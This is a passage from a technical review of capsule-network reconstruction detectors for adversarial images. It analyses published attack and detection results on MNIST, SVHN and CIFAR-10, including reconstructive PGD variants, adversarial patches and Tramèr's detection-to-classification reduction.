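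For their black-box test, Qin and colleagues used a substitute network with the same architecture as the target and reported results only for MNIST. Targeted PGD images fooled the capsule network 1.5% of the time, CNN+CR 7.8% and CNN+R 7.4%. With untargeted PGD, the rates were 8.5%, 32.6% and 27.6%. The detector caught every image that fooled a network. In the 2020 version of the paper, they wrote that the CNNs had higher undetected rates, but the undetected rates they reported for PGD are all zero. In their July 2019 preprint, the same sentence has "success rate", which matches the data.

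The low success rates should be read with some caution. Adversarial images made on a capsule network transferred poorly in Gu and colleagues' tests, so a substitute capsule network may be a poor choice for an attacker. Qin and colleagues didn't try PGD images made on a CNN.

The detector was also tested on Corrupted MNIST, which contains digits altered by noise, blur, fog, stray lines and similar effects. These changes hardly affect human readers and were not optimised to fool a network. The undetected rate here is the share of images that the network misclassifies and the detector does not flag.

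The capsule network's rate of undetected errors was at most 4.1% on any of the 17 corruptions, and often zero. The networks differed most on images with altered contrast. The capsule network misclassified 92% of those images but flagged every error. CNN+CR misclassified 72%, and its undetected errors made up 32.6% of all the altered-contrast images. For CNN+R, the figures were 73.4% and 49.4%.

The capsule network was often the least accurate of the three networks, sometimes by a lot. It misclassified 70.6% of frosted digits, compared with 37.6% for CNN+CR and 36.2% for CNN+R. It flagged all of those errors, but someone would have to deal with the rejected images.

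The published figures don't include how many correctly classified digits the detector also flagged. Flagging every frosted digit is a success if the goal is to detect unusual inputs, but it may be a serious problem for a system that has to read those digits. The undetected rate doesn't reflect this problem.

Blur was the hardest corruption to detect. The capsule network misclassified 10.3% of blurred digits, and the reconstruction-error check missed about 40% of those errors. A decoder tends to smooth out detail, so a blurred digit may be closer to its reconstruction than a sharp one would be.

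### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a visible block of pixels that makes a classifier give the attacker's chosen answer when placed in a scene. The attacker designs one patch to work across many images, positions and angles, and may change its pixels without limit. Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020) reasoned in *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks* that such an obvious change should be easier to detect than faint noise spread over the image.

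The experiments compared three networks with class-conditional decoders. The first was a CNN based on AlexNet, altered so that each class had its own 16 values, as in CNN+CR. The second was the 2018 capsule network with EM routing. The third was an improved version of that capsule network, which randomly switches off capsules during training and adds a learned constant to each vote. These changes raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.0% to 76.2%, still below the CNN's 80.8%.

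The patches covered 40% of the image, because smaller ones did not fool the classifiers. Deng and colleagues designed the plain patch only to make the network output class 0. They designed the adaptive patch to reduce the reconstruction error as well, and tried 14 different weights for that second goal. The table shows results for the weight that worked best for the attacker. Each entry gives the percentage of patched images that fooled the classifier, then the percentage that also escaped detection.

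| Dataset | Network | Plain patch | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CNN | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.2 |
| MNIST | Capsules | 5.2 / 0.3 | 2.5 / 0.6 |
| MNIST | Improved capsules | 2.6 / 0.1 | 1.7 / 0.6 |
| SVHN | CNN | 2.6 / 1.9 | 3.5 / 2.6 |
| SVHN | Capsules | 14.7 / 2.3 | 12.2 / 10.6 |
| SVHN | Improved capsules | 16.2 / 6.5 | 14.2 / 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN | 30.7 / 23.5 | 44.9 / 35.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Capsules | 56.5 / 27.1 | 56.8 / 47.2 |
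| CIFAR-10 | Improved capsules | 38.0 / 24.8 | 36.5 / 29.4 |

The MNIST results provide little evidence about detection because the patches rarely worked. On SVHN, the capsule networks were easier to fool than the CNN, but their detectors caught most of the plain patches that succeeded. Adaptive patches largely removed that protection. For the original capsule network, the share of successful patches that escaped detection rose from 16% to 87%.

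Deng and colleagues conclude that the detector retains some of its effectiveness against adaptive patches. On CIFAR-10, it caught between 17% and 21% of the adaptive patches that fooled each network. This technically supports their conclusion, but it is a poor result, because each patch hides two-fifths of the picture and a person would notice every one.

The ranking of the networks also changed with the dataset. Against adaptive patches, the CNN had the lowest undetected rate on SVHN and the improved capsule network had the lowest on CIFAR-10. The experiments were digital simulations without printed patches or cameras. Deng and colleagues designed the patches using the test images and set the detection threshold using clean versions of the same images, so the exact rates might differ on new data.

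### Colour photographs and backgrounds

Every set of results gets worse as the images become more complex, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the distance measure. Pixel distance is a reasonable guide to whether two digits look alike, but two photographs of the same kind of object can differ at almost every pixel.

The noise an attack adds can be too small to distinguish from the decoder's ordinary errors. Suppose a decoder is off by 0.15 of the pixel range at each of the 3,072 values in a clean colour photograph, giving a reconstruction error of about 8.3. An attack with a budget of 8/255 adds noise with a length of at most 1.7. If this noise is unrelated to the decoder's errors, the total rises only to about 8.5. Reconstruction errors could easily vary by more than this between clean photographs, so the detector would have to rely on the wrong class producing a visibly different reconstruction.

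Frosst and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues in their 2019 preprint, named CIFAR-10 as a dataset on which the pixel distance between images does not reflect their difference in meaning. For the 2020 version, Qin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 with a deeper decoder and listed it among the datasets where the two roughly agree. They kept the warning for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Deng and colleagues, however, found that reconstruction errors were larger and more variable on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN than on MNIST.

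*MixDefense* (2021) replaces pixel distance with a similarity measure learned from data. Its detector also rebuilds the input according to the predicted label, then uses this measure to compare the two images. This addresses the problem with pixel distance while keeping the central idea that an image should resemble its predicted class.

Backgrounds are a separate difficulty because the decoder receives features of one class but has to rebuild the entire image. This works for a digit on an empty background, but for a dog on a sofa, the features would also have to describe the sofa, or the reconstruction would be poor even when the classification was right. Qin and colleagues call attempting this on ImageNet "misguided". Deng and colleagues suggest that a network would first have to separate the object from its surroundings. In 2025, Sabour still described earlier capsule networks as struggling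 with complex images with backgrounds and texture.

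## Attacks that also reduce the reconstruction error

The reconstruction detector flags an image only if it lies too far from its reconstruction. An attacker who knows this can alter the image to both fool the classifier and reduce that distance. Frosst and colleagues tried such an attack on DARCCC in 2018 and found that giving the reconstruction enough weight to avoid detection often prevented the misclassification. Qin and colleagues then developed the idea into what they call the reconstructive attack and ran it on all three of their networks.

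There was good reason to expect attacks that also reduce the reconstruction error to work, because earlier detectors had fared badly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial examples were not intrinsic to them. Many of the detectors missed attacks even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

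### The two stages of R-PGD

R-PGD is the version of the reconstructive attack based on PGD. Each iteration has two stages. The first changes the perturbation $\delta$ to raise the classification loss:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\Big(\delta + c\,\beta\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta,\, y)\big)\Big)$$

The second starts from the new $\delta$ and lowers the reconstruction error:

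$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\Big(\delta - c\,(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_\delta \lVert r(v_{f(x+\delta)}) - (x+\delta)\rVert_2\big)\Big)$$

Here $c$ is the step size, 0.01 in these experiments, and clipping keeps every pixel within the budget. The weight $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The attack is ordinary PGD at $\beta = 1$, where the second stage does nothing, and only improves the reconstruction at $\beta = 0$.

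Both stages use only the signs of their gradients, so $\beta$ mainly determines which goal takes priority at pixels where the two conflict. At $\beta = 0.7$, the first stage moves a pixel by 0.007 and the second by 0.003. The pixel therefore moves by 0.010 if the stages agree on the direction, and by 0.004 in the first stage's direction if they disagree. At $\beta = 0.3$, a pixel on which they disagree moves in the second stage's direction instead.

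The second stage can lower the error by moving the image towards its reconstruction, or by changing the pose parameters so that the decoder draws something closer to the image. In the invented example from the previous section, a 4 misclassified as a 3 had a reconstruction error of 5.6, and the threshold was 4.0. Most of the error came from 50 pixels where the image and its reconstruction differed by 0.7. Suppose the reconstruction stays the same and the attacker moves those pixels towards it by the full MNIST budget of 0.3. The difference at each pixel falls to 0.4, and the error becomes $\sqrt{50 \times 0.16 + 734 \times 0.01} \approx 3.9$, so the detector accepts the image.

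In a targeted attack, the first stage lowers the loss for the target class, and the second reduces the error of the reconstruction from the target class's capsule. Qin and colleagues also tried minimising a weighted sum of the two losses in a single step, but this attack was weaker. When the step uses only the sign of the gradient, the loss with the larger weighted gradient at a pixel determines which way that pixel moves, so one loss can easily override the other.

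The untargeted version is at a disadvantage because its second stage uses the capsule for whichever class the network currently predicts, which is the correct class until the attack succeeds. In the early iterations, therefore, the second stage makes an image of a 4, for example, easier to reconstruct as a 4, which doesn't help the attacker.

### Results on the three networks

Qin and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for each network and dataset to maximise the undetected rate, and used the same budgets as for ordinary PGD. Each entry in the table gives the success rate, the undetected rate, and the share of successful attacks that escaped detection (the undetected rate divided by the success rate), all as percentages.

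| Dataset | R-PGD attack | Capsules | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Targeted | 50.7 / 33.7 / 66 | 98.6 / 68.1 / 69 | 95.5 / 71.2 / 75 |
| MNIST | Untargeted | 88.1 / 37.9 / 43 | 99.4 / 87.7 / 88 | 95.1 / 70.5 / 74 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Targeted | 53.7 / 29.8 / 55 | 78.1 / 72.0 / 92 | 94.6 / 88.4 / 93 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Untargeted | 84.9 / 75.5 / 89 | 91.5 / 86.0 / 94 | 98.9 / 90.0 / 91 |
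| SVHN | Targeted | 82.0 / 79.2 / 97 | 99.0 / 97.9 / 99 | 99.5 / 99.3 / 100 |
| SVHN | Untargeted | 98.9 / 97.5 / 99 | 99.9 / 99.5 / 100 | 100.0 / 99.9 / 100 |

The targeted Fashion-MNIST figures for CNN+CR come from the paper's appendix. The main table has 89.8 and 84.4 instead, probably because of a copying error, since the appendix lists those figures for an untargeted attack based on BIM. With either pair, more than 90% of the successful attacks escaped detection.

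Attacks on the capsule network had the lowest success rate and the lowest undetected rate in every row. Even so, the detector was much less effective than it had been against PGD. On MNIST, it had caught every successful PGD attack on all three networks, but targeted R-PGD fooled the capsule network undetected in about a third of attempts and the two CNNs in about 70%. On SVHN, 97.5% of untargeted attempts fooled the capsule network without being flagged.

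Qin and colleagues write that the reconstructive attack is significantly less successful at changing the prediction than the standard one. For the capsule network, this is mainly true on MNIST, where targeted success fell from 86% to 51%. On the two harder datasets, avoiding the detector barely reduced targeted success, which fell from 55% to 54% on Fashion-MNIST and from 84% to 82% on SVHN.

### The classifier's share of the advantage

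Dividing the undetected rate by the success rate makes sense only if both come from the same value of $\beta$. Qin and colleagues don't say that they used the same value for both, but their results suggest they did. R-PGD reproduces ordinary PGD at $\beta = 1$, so if they had chosen a separate $\beta$ to maximise the success rate, that rate would have been at least as high as PGD's. On MNIST, the capsule network's targeted success rate was 35 points lower under R-PGD than under PGD.

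On MNIST, the detector was almost equally poor on all three networks under targeted attack. It missed 66% of the successful attacks on the capsule network and 69% of those on CNN+CR. The capsule network's undetected rate was about half that of CNN+CR, almost entirely because fewer attacks made its classifier predict the chosen class.

On Fashion-MNIST, the detector also missed a smaller share of the successful targeted attacks on the capsule network (55%) than on CNN+CR (92%). The undetected rate for CNN+CR was 2.4 times as high as the capsule network's, because attacks on CNN+CR succeeded 1.45 times as often and the successful ones escaped detection 1.66 times as often.

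If a classifier is hard to fool, the attacker has to give more weight to fooling it and less to reducing the reconstruction error. A more robust classifier can therefore reduce the share of attacks that go undetected, even if its reconstructions are no better at exposing them.

Most of this advantage disappeared on Fashion-MNIST when the attack was untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counted as a success. The share of successful attacks that escaped the capsule network's detector rose to 89%, and the undetected rate rose from 30% to 76%. On MNIST, the share that escaped fell from 66% to 43%, which is the capsule detector's best result against R-PGD. However, there are good reasons to think that a better untargeted attack would have escaped detection more often.

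### Signs that stronger attacks were possible

Untargeted R-PGD had an easier task than targeted R-PGD, but on MNIST it raised the capsule network's undetected rate only from the targeted attack's 33.7% to 37.9%. For CNN+R, the untargeted rate was slightly lower than the targeted one.

The attacker could instead have run the targeted attack on all nine wrong classes and kept any image that passed. If the nine attempts on an image were independent and each had a 33.7% chance of success, about 98% of images would produce at least one undetected error. The attempts are not independent, because some digits are harder to alter than others, so the true figure is probably lower, though it could still be far above 38%.

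On SVHN, targeted Carlini-Wagner, which is not designed to evade the detector, left 90% of attempts on the capsule network undetected, compared with 79% for targeted R-PGD, which is. The two attacks work under different constraints, since Carlini-Wagner has no fixed limit on the change to each pixel. A natural next attack would add the reconstruction error to the Carlini-Wagner objective, but neither Qin and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues report one.

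The starting point also mattered. Unlike BIM, PGD usually starts from a random point within the allowed perturbation. On MNIST, the reconstructive version of BIM had a targeted undetected rate of 65.9% on CNN+R, about 5 percentage points lower than R-PGD. Restarting R-PGD from several points and keeping the best result could therefore have produced more undetected errors.

R-PGD also keeps lowering an image's reconstruction error after it has fallen below the detection threshold, although it could use those changes to fool the classifier instead. A white-box attacker knows the threshold and could switch off the second stage once the error is below it. Such an attacker could also choose $\beta$ separately for each image, whereas Qin and colleagues used one value for each network and dataset.

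Transferred attacks were much weaker. Qin and colleagues made R-PGD images on substitute MNIST networks and tested them on the real ones. Targeted images fooled the capsule network 4.2% of the time and escaped detection 1.0% of the time. The figures were 18.3% and 11.0% for CNN+CR, and 11.3% and 4.8% for CNN+R. Untargeted images escaped detection 2.4%, 24.9% and 8.9% of the time, respectively. No ordinary PGD images escaped detection in the same test.

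Each substitute had the same architecture as its target, as in the earlier transfer tests, so an attacker might do better against the capsule network by using a CNN as the substitute.

### Adding Vote-Attack

On a capsule network, the first stage of R-PGD passes its gradient back through routing. Gu and colleagues avoided this by combining R-PGD with Vote-Attack. They tested the combined attack on the original 2017 architecture and set the detection threshold at the same 95th percentile.

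The table gives their results for untargeted PGD. Each entry again shows the success rate, the undetected rate and the share of successful attacks that escaped detection, in per cent. "Capsules" and "votes" indicate which part of the network the attack on the classifier targets.

| Dataset | PGD, capsules | PGD, votes | R-PGD, capsules | R-PGD, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77.9 / 33.1 / 42 | 93.4 / 34.1 / 37 | 77.2 / 57.8 / 75 | 93.4 / 67.1 / 72 |
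| Fashion-MNIST | 90.6 / 51.4 / 57 | 94.7 / 55.3 / 58 | 89.7 / 78.2 / 87 | 95.6 / 86.1 / 90 |
| SVHN | 99.6 / 92.2 / 93 | 99.9 / 93.3 / 93 | 97.8 / 94.7 / 97 | 100 / 96.8 / 97 |

Vote-Attack raised the undetected rate under R-PGD by 9.3 percentage points on MNIST, 7.9 on Fashion-MNIST and 2.1 on SVHN. Most of the gain came from fooling the classifier more often. The share of successful attacks that escaped detection rose by about 3 points on Fashion-MNIST, stayed the same on SVHN and fell slightly on MNIST.

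This makes sense because the second stage, as Gu and colleagues write it, still reconstructs the image from an output capsule. Its gradient therefore passes through routing even when the first stage avoids it. An attack that bypassed routing in both stages might escape more often. (Their printed formula for the second stage has a plus sign where Qin and colleagues have a minus. Taken literally, it would raise the reconstruction error, but the higher undetected rates indicate that the attack they ran lowered it.)

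On Fashion-MNIST, Vote-Attack also changed the ranking of the networks. Under R-PGD, the undetected rate was 81.2% for CNN+CR and 92.1% for CNN+R. The capsule network had the lowest rate, 78.2%, when the attack targeted its output capsules, but Vote-Attack raised its rate to 86.1%, above that of CNN+CR. The three networks' clean accuracies were within a percentage point of one another, so they don't explain the change.

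The two groups' figures are hard to combine because their baselines differ so much. In Qin and colleagues' test on MNIST, ordinary untargeted PGD fooled the capsule network 99% of the time, and the detector caught every case. In Gu and colleagues' test, the attack fooled the network 77.9% of the time, and 33.1% of all attempts went undetected. Under R-PGD, the undetected rate was 57.8% in Gu and colleagues' test and 37.9% in Qin and colleagues'.

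Fewer steps or a smaller budget could produce this pattern, because the attack would fool the classifier on fewer images but leave less noise for the detector to pick up. Differences between the trained networks could also contribute. If the budget is the reason, Qin and colleagues' attacker would have done better using less of the permitted 0.3, since any image within a smaller budget is also within the larger one.

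Small differences in Gu and colleagues' table deserve little weight. One SVHN entry, for the single-step version of the attack, has an undetected rate of 90.8% and a success rate of 90.6%, which is impossible because an attack counts as undetected only if it also succeeds.

### From robust detection to robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that one can build a classifier robust to changes of size $\varepsilon/2$ from any detector robust to changes of size $\varepsilon$. This gives another way to judge a detection claim, since trying one attack after another can't establish how well a detector would withstand the best possible attack.

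A detector in this proof is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on a given image if it accepts the clean version and classifies it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within $\varepsilon$. The new classifier uses the detector as follows:

1. Run the detector on the received image. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within $\varepsilon/2$ of that image for another that the detector accepts, and output the label of the image found.
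3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 8 brightness levels, and an attacker changes each pixel of a cat photograph by up to 4. If the detector accepts the altered photograph, it must label the photograph a cat, because the change is within 8 levels. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches for an accepted image within 4 levels of the altered photograph. At least one exists, because the original is in that range and the detector accepts it. Every image in the range is within 8 levels of the original, so the detector either rejects it or labels it a cat. The classifier therefore outputs "cat" whichever accepted image it finds.

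Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

The reduction also works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust within $\varepsilon/2$, one can build a detector that rejects any image with a differently classified neighbour within $\varepsilon/2$. To fool this detector, an attacker would need an image whose neighbours all have the same wrong label. If that image is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, the point halfway between them is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both. The classifier's robustness around the original means it labels that point correctly, so the detector rejects the attacker's image.

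Unlike the first construction, this detector rejects clean images that lie too close to a different classification, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the original classifier's robust accuracy.

### Testing published detection claims

Tramèr applied the result to 14 published detectors. He estimated the robust accuracy claimed for each one by subtracting the clean error, the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks from 100%. The same image can count towards more than one of these figures, so the claimed accuracy may be higher than the estimate.

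For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector with 5% clean error, 20% false positives and at most 19% missed attacks, for changes of up to 4.0 in Euclidean distance. That is at least 56% robust accuracy with detection, which by the theorem implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance. Raghuram and colleagues had used an adaptive attack, so an attack can be much too weak even if it takes the detector into account.

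Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far more robust than the best ones known at the time. Tramèr notes that either the researchers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification, or their detection results were wrong. Later attacks had broken several of the detectors.

Results for certified defences, whose guarantees hold against every permitted attack, closely match the predicted factor of two. One certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% with perturbations of up to 8/255.

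The classifier in the proof is impractical because its search is an optimisation problem that nobody can solve reliably for a deep network. Its existence might therefore seem unsurprising, but Tramèr replies that robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. Adversarial training already achieves 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but generalises poorly to new ones. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, which makes a breakthrough implausible but not impossible.

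The theorem also requires robustness against every change within $\varepsilon$, whereas most detection papers report results for particular attacks. Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. The measure of change must also satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning the direct distance between two images can't exceed the distance through a third. The largest pixel change and Euclidean distance satisfy it, but the usual measure of an adversarial patch's size doesn't, so the theorem doesn't cover the patch experiments by Deng and colleagues.

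Tramèr's definition also lets a detector reject any altered image without penalty, even if the change is imperceptible and harmless. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) instead lets the penalty for a rejection depend on the size of the change. It analyses a two-class problem in which a classifier makes no errors on clean images, and adds a band around the decision boundary where the system rejects its input.

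If the band extends a distance $\delta\varepsilon$ to each side of the boundary, an attacker can cause an error only on images within $(1-\delta)\varepsilon$ of it. With a budget of 8 levels and $\delta = 1/4$, that distance falls from 8 levels to 6, but the attacker can force a rejection on images between 6 and 10 levels from the boundary. The reject option therefore reduces the total loss if the loss from those rejections is small enough. At $\delta = 1/2$, the maximum distance for an error is half the budget, consistent with Tramèr's factor of two.

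### The capsule detector under the same test

Qin and colleagues' detector isn't among the 14, but the same calculation works for it. On MNIST, the capsule network had 0.6% clean error and about 5% false positives, and ordinary PGD had an undetected rate of zero. Together, these figures give about 94% robust accuracy with detection at a budget of 0.3, which implies a classifier with 94% robust accuracy at 0.15. That would not have been remarkable, since Tramèr measured 94% for an adversarially trained network at 0.25.

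Tramèr's test would therefore not have flagged the MNIST result, even though R-PGD later produced undetected errors on more than a third of the images. A detector that passes the test may still be weak, though failing it is a reason for suspicion.

R-PGD's untargeted undetected rate of 37.9% puts the capsule network's robust accuracy with detection on MNIST between 56% and 62%, depending on how much the different errors overlap. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified more than 89% of images correctly at the same budget, without rejecting any. This comparison may somewhat understate the capsule network's robustness, because it counts every undetected change of class as an error, even if the altered digit now looks like the target.

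The test is stronger on CIFAR-10. In 2020, Qin and colleagues claimed to detect standard attacks on both SVHN and CIFAR-10 with a low false positive rate, using a new capsule network and two additional detectors. They allowed perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so Tramèr's test compares their detector with classifiers evaluated at 4/255. In 2021, the best such classifier trained without extra data had about 79% robust accuracy. A detector that exceeded this accuracy at 8/255, after subtracting clean errors and false alarms, would imply a better classifier than any then known.

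## The deflecting model and its three detectors

R-PGD defeated the reconstruction detector by lowering the reconstruction error, the only quantity the detector measured. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin and colleagues (2020) kept that detector, added two more, and trained a new capsule network, the deflecting model, to use with them. Frosst, a co-author, had said in a talk reported by the technology news outlet Synced (2019) that he wanted to avoid "the cycle problem", in which researchers publish a defence and someone soon designs an attack that breaks it.

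The extra detectors serve this aim by giving the attacker more conditions to meet. An altered 4 that the network classifies as a 3 passes all three detectors only if the capsule for 3 reconstructs it closely, no other capsule reconstructs it more closely, and the network also classifies the reconstruction as a 3. Frosst argued that this forces the attacker to produce an image that really resembles the target class, and Qin and colleagues later tested this claim with human participants.

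### Background capsules and the cycle-consistency loss

The deflecting model has one capsule for each class and some for the background. Only the class capsules compete to determine the prediction. The decoder receives the pose parameters of the winning class capsule and of the background capsules, with zeros in place of the other class capsules.

The background capsules can help with photographs such as the dog on a sofa, because the class capsule doesn't have to encode the sofa as well as the dog. The decoder is then more likely to reconstruct a correctly classified photograph well, so a poor reconstruction is stronger evidence that the class is wrong.

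However, a background capsule can also record the shape of the dog. The decoder could then draw the dog whichever class the network predicted. If the background capsules held all the information the decoder used, the reconstructions for every class would be identical, and the reconstruction error could stay low after a successful attack. CNN+R has a similar weakness.

Qin and colleagues also added a cycle-consistency loss to the training. The network classifies an image, reconstructs it from the winning capsule, and classifies the reconstruction. The loss penalises the network if the second classification differs from the first. (This cycle, from image to reconstruction and back through the classifier, has nothing to do with Frosst's "cycle problem".)

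The cycle-consistency loss encourages the decoder to keep the features that the classifier uses. Without it, the decoder is trained only to match pixels. It could get a fairly low error on a photograph by producing a smear of roughly the right colours, which the classifier might assign to almost any class. The loss should also reduce false alarms on clean images, because one of the new detectors flags an image if the classifier assigns its reconstruction to a different class.

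However, the loss only requires the network to classify the reconstruction correctly. A decoder could satisfy it by adding a faint pattern that pushes the classifier towards the right class but is meaningless to a person. The loss also doesn't stop background capsules from recording the class, since the network would still classify a dog drawn from background information as a dog.

### What each detector tests

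Let $k = f(x)$ be the predicted class for image $x$. Let $\hat{x}_i$ be the image that the decoder produces from class capsule $i$ and the background capsules, and let $d_i = \lVert \hat{x}_i - x\rVert_2$ be its distance from the input. The three detectors are:

- The global threshold detector flags the image if $d_k > \theta$. This is the test from the earlier papers.
- The local best detector flags the image if $d_i < d_k$ for any other class $i$, meaning that another class reconstructs the input better than the predicted one.
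- The cycle-consistency detector flags the image if $f(\hat{x}_k) \neq k$, meaning that the network assigns the reconstruction to a different class.

Qin and colleagues illustrate the tests with a 4 that PGD has altered so that the network classifies it as a 3. For the clean 4, the winning capsule is the one for 4, and its reconstruction should look like the input. The reconstruction error should therefore be below the threshold and smaller than the other capsules' errors, and the network should classify the reconstruction as a 4 too.

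After the attack, the capsule for 3 wins, but the image still looks like a 4 to a person. The decoder rebuilds the image from the capsule for 3. If the reconstruction is far enough from the input, the first detector flags the input. If not, the second detector still flags it if the capsule for 4 produces a closer match. In the published example, the network classified the reconstruction from the capsule for 3 as a 4, so the third detector flags the input regardless of the two distances.

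The second detector can catch attacks that the first misses because it compares reconstruction distances for the same image. Suppose the threshold is 8.0 and the altered 4 is classified as a 3. The reconstruction from the capsule for 3 has a distance of 6.9 from the image, and the one from the capsule for 4 has a distance of 5.8. The image passes the threshold, perhaps because it has a plain background that any capsule can reconstruct, but the local best detector flags it because 5.8 is less than 6.9. Comparing distances for the same image also helps with the problem of using one threshold for both easy and difficult images.

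The third detector may even work better when background capsules record the class. If they record the shape of a 4, the decoder may draw a 4 even though the capsule for 3 has won. The reconstruction is then close to the input, so the first detector is likely to miss the attack, but the network will probably classify the reconstruction as a 4. To get past the third detector, the attacker would have to change what the background capsules record as well as the prediction.

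Each additional detector can also flag more clean images. The developer can tune the first detector through $\theta$, but the other two have no threshold and flag a fixed share of clean images. If those two together flag 3% and the total must stay at 5%, the developer has to choose $\theta$ so that the first adds no more than two percentage points. The combined detector may therefore use a looser threshold than the original detector did at the same 5% false positive rate.

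### CC-PGD, the adaptive attack

CC-PGD extends R-PGD, the 2019 attack by Qin and colleagues, to account for the cycle-consistency detector. The attacker now tries to make the network give the target label to the reconstruction from the target class's capsule as well as to the altered image. For the altered 4, the decoder has to produce an image that the network classifies as a 3.

The attack uses a combined loss with three weights, which Qin and colleagues set to 1, 0 and 20. The term with zero weight has no effect on the image. As in the weighted-sum version of R-PGD, one term can override another. If the terms weighted 1 and 20 conflict at a pixel, the heavier one determines whether the pixel gets brighter or darker, unless the other's gradient there is more than 20 times as large.

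The attack doesn't target the local best detector. Targeting it would make the attack more complicated and take more compute, since every class capsule would have to produce a reconstruction at every step. The detector's output is also just yes or no, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. And its test overlaps with those of the other detectors, because when the target capsule reconstructs an image well, another capsule is less likely to reconstruct it better.

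These are reasonable grounds for simplifying an attack, but they leave the evaluation incomplete. An attacker could replace the yes-or-no test with a term such as

$$\max\Big(0,\; d_t - \min_{i\neq t} d_i\Big)$$

where $t$ is the target class. The term is zero once the target capsule gives the best reconstruction. In the example above it is 6.9 − 5.8 = 1.1. The attacker can reduce it by improving the reconstruction from the capsule for 3 or by spoiling the one from the capsule for 4. Spoiling the second may be fairly easy, since even FGSM did so in Frosst and colleagues' 2018 tests.

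Any attack that only the local best detector caught is weak evidence for the defence, because the attacker did not directly try to evade that detector. Adding a term for it to the attack's objective might reduce the success rate, since the attack would have another goal to satisfy within the same budget. Someone would have to run the modified attack to find out whether the undetected rate rises or falls.

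### Success rates on SVHN and CIFAR-10

The table gives the deflecting model's clean accuracy and the success rates of the two white-box attacks, in per cent. Both attacks are targeted.

| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | PGD success | CC-PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 16/255 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 69.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 92.6 | 49.3 | 46.8 |

On SVHN, the deflecting model classifies clean images much more accurately than the 2019 capsule network, with an error of 3.5% compared with 10.7%, but it is no harder to fool. Targeted PGD fooled the older network 84% of the time with a budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), and the new one 96% of the time with only 16/255. The comparison is rough because the networks and attack settings differ, but the defence clearly depends on its detectors on this dataset.

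Trying to evade the detectors lowered the attacker's success rate by 27 percentage points on SVHN but only 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. The small drop on CIFAR-10 may mean that the detectors added little difficulty for the attacker, or that the attack made little progress in evading them.

### The undetected rate on CIFAR-10

At a 5% false positive rate, Qin and colleagues report an undetected rate of 28.9% on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive attack, compared with 97.8% and 98.4% for two earlier detectors. However, the classifier provides most of the protection behind the 28.9%.

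If CC-PGD's success rate of 46.8% applies to the same experiment, then about 62% of the successful attacks escaped all three detectors (28.9 divided by 46.8). Out of 1,000 attempts, 532 would fail to produce the target class, 179 would fool the classifier but be caught, and 289 would fool it undetected. About three-quarters of the attempts that the defence stopped would have failed without any detector.

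The figures for the two earlier detectors come from another paper, in which other researchers attacked those detectors with a method of their own. They give the share of adversarial images that the detectors missed, which corresponds to detection rates of 2.2% and 1.6%. The closest capsule figure is 62%, since it also leaves out attempts that never fooled the classifier. This would still make the deflecting model's detectors better than the other two, but by about 36 percentage points, not 69. Even that gap is uncertain, because nobody ran the same attack on all three defences.

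The CIFAR-10 result also depends heavily on PGD's low success rate. PGD failed to produce the target class in about half its attempts, whereas an attack with no limit on the perturbation always succeeded. Every image therefore has an adversarial version at some distance. Some of these versions may lie outside PGD's limit of 8/255, but PGD's failures don't show how many.

An attack that often gets stuck at small budgets can still pass the two sanity checks described earlier. More steps don't help an attack that has stopped improving, and a very large budget can make up for a poor choice of direction. More random starting points, a different loss, or adversarial images transferred from a strong CNN would be a better check.

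A rise in the attack's success rate could matter more than any change to the detectors. If a stronger attack produced the target class in 90% of attempts and 62% of those still escaped detection, the undetected rate would be about 56%. The 62% share might fall if the stronger attack succeeded on images that are harder to disguise, or rise if it had more of its budget left to improve the reconstruction.

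All the attacks were targeted, so an attacker with a photograph of a cat might have to make the model classify it as a ship, when a dog would have been much easier to reach and to reconstruct. An untargeted attacker, who needs only a wrong answer, should do at least as well, because they can run CC-PGD with a random target and also count any other undetected error as a success.

Tramèr's reduction allows another rough check of the claim. Subtracting the clean error (7.4%), the false positives (5%) and the undetected attacks (28.9%) from 100% leaves about 59% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. By the reduction, this implies a classifier with about 59% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier had reached 79% at 4/255 by 2021, so the claim is not implausible.

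It is not especially impressive either. By the reverse construction, a classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 would give a detector with the same accuracy at 8/255, though nobody could run that detector reliably in practice. The estimate for the deflecting model is also generous because it counts only targeted errors, but like the earlier estimate for MNIST, it counts any deflected attacks as errors.

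### The single routing iteration

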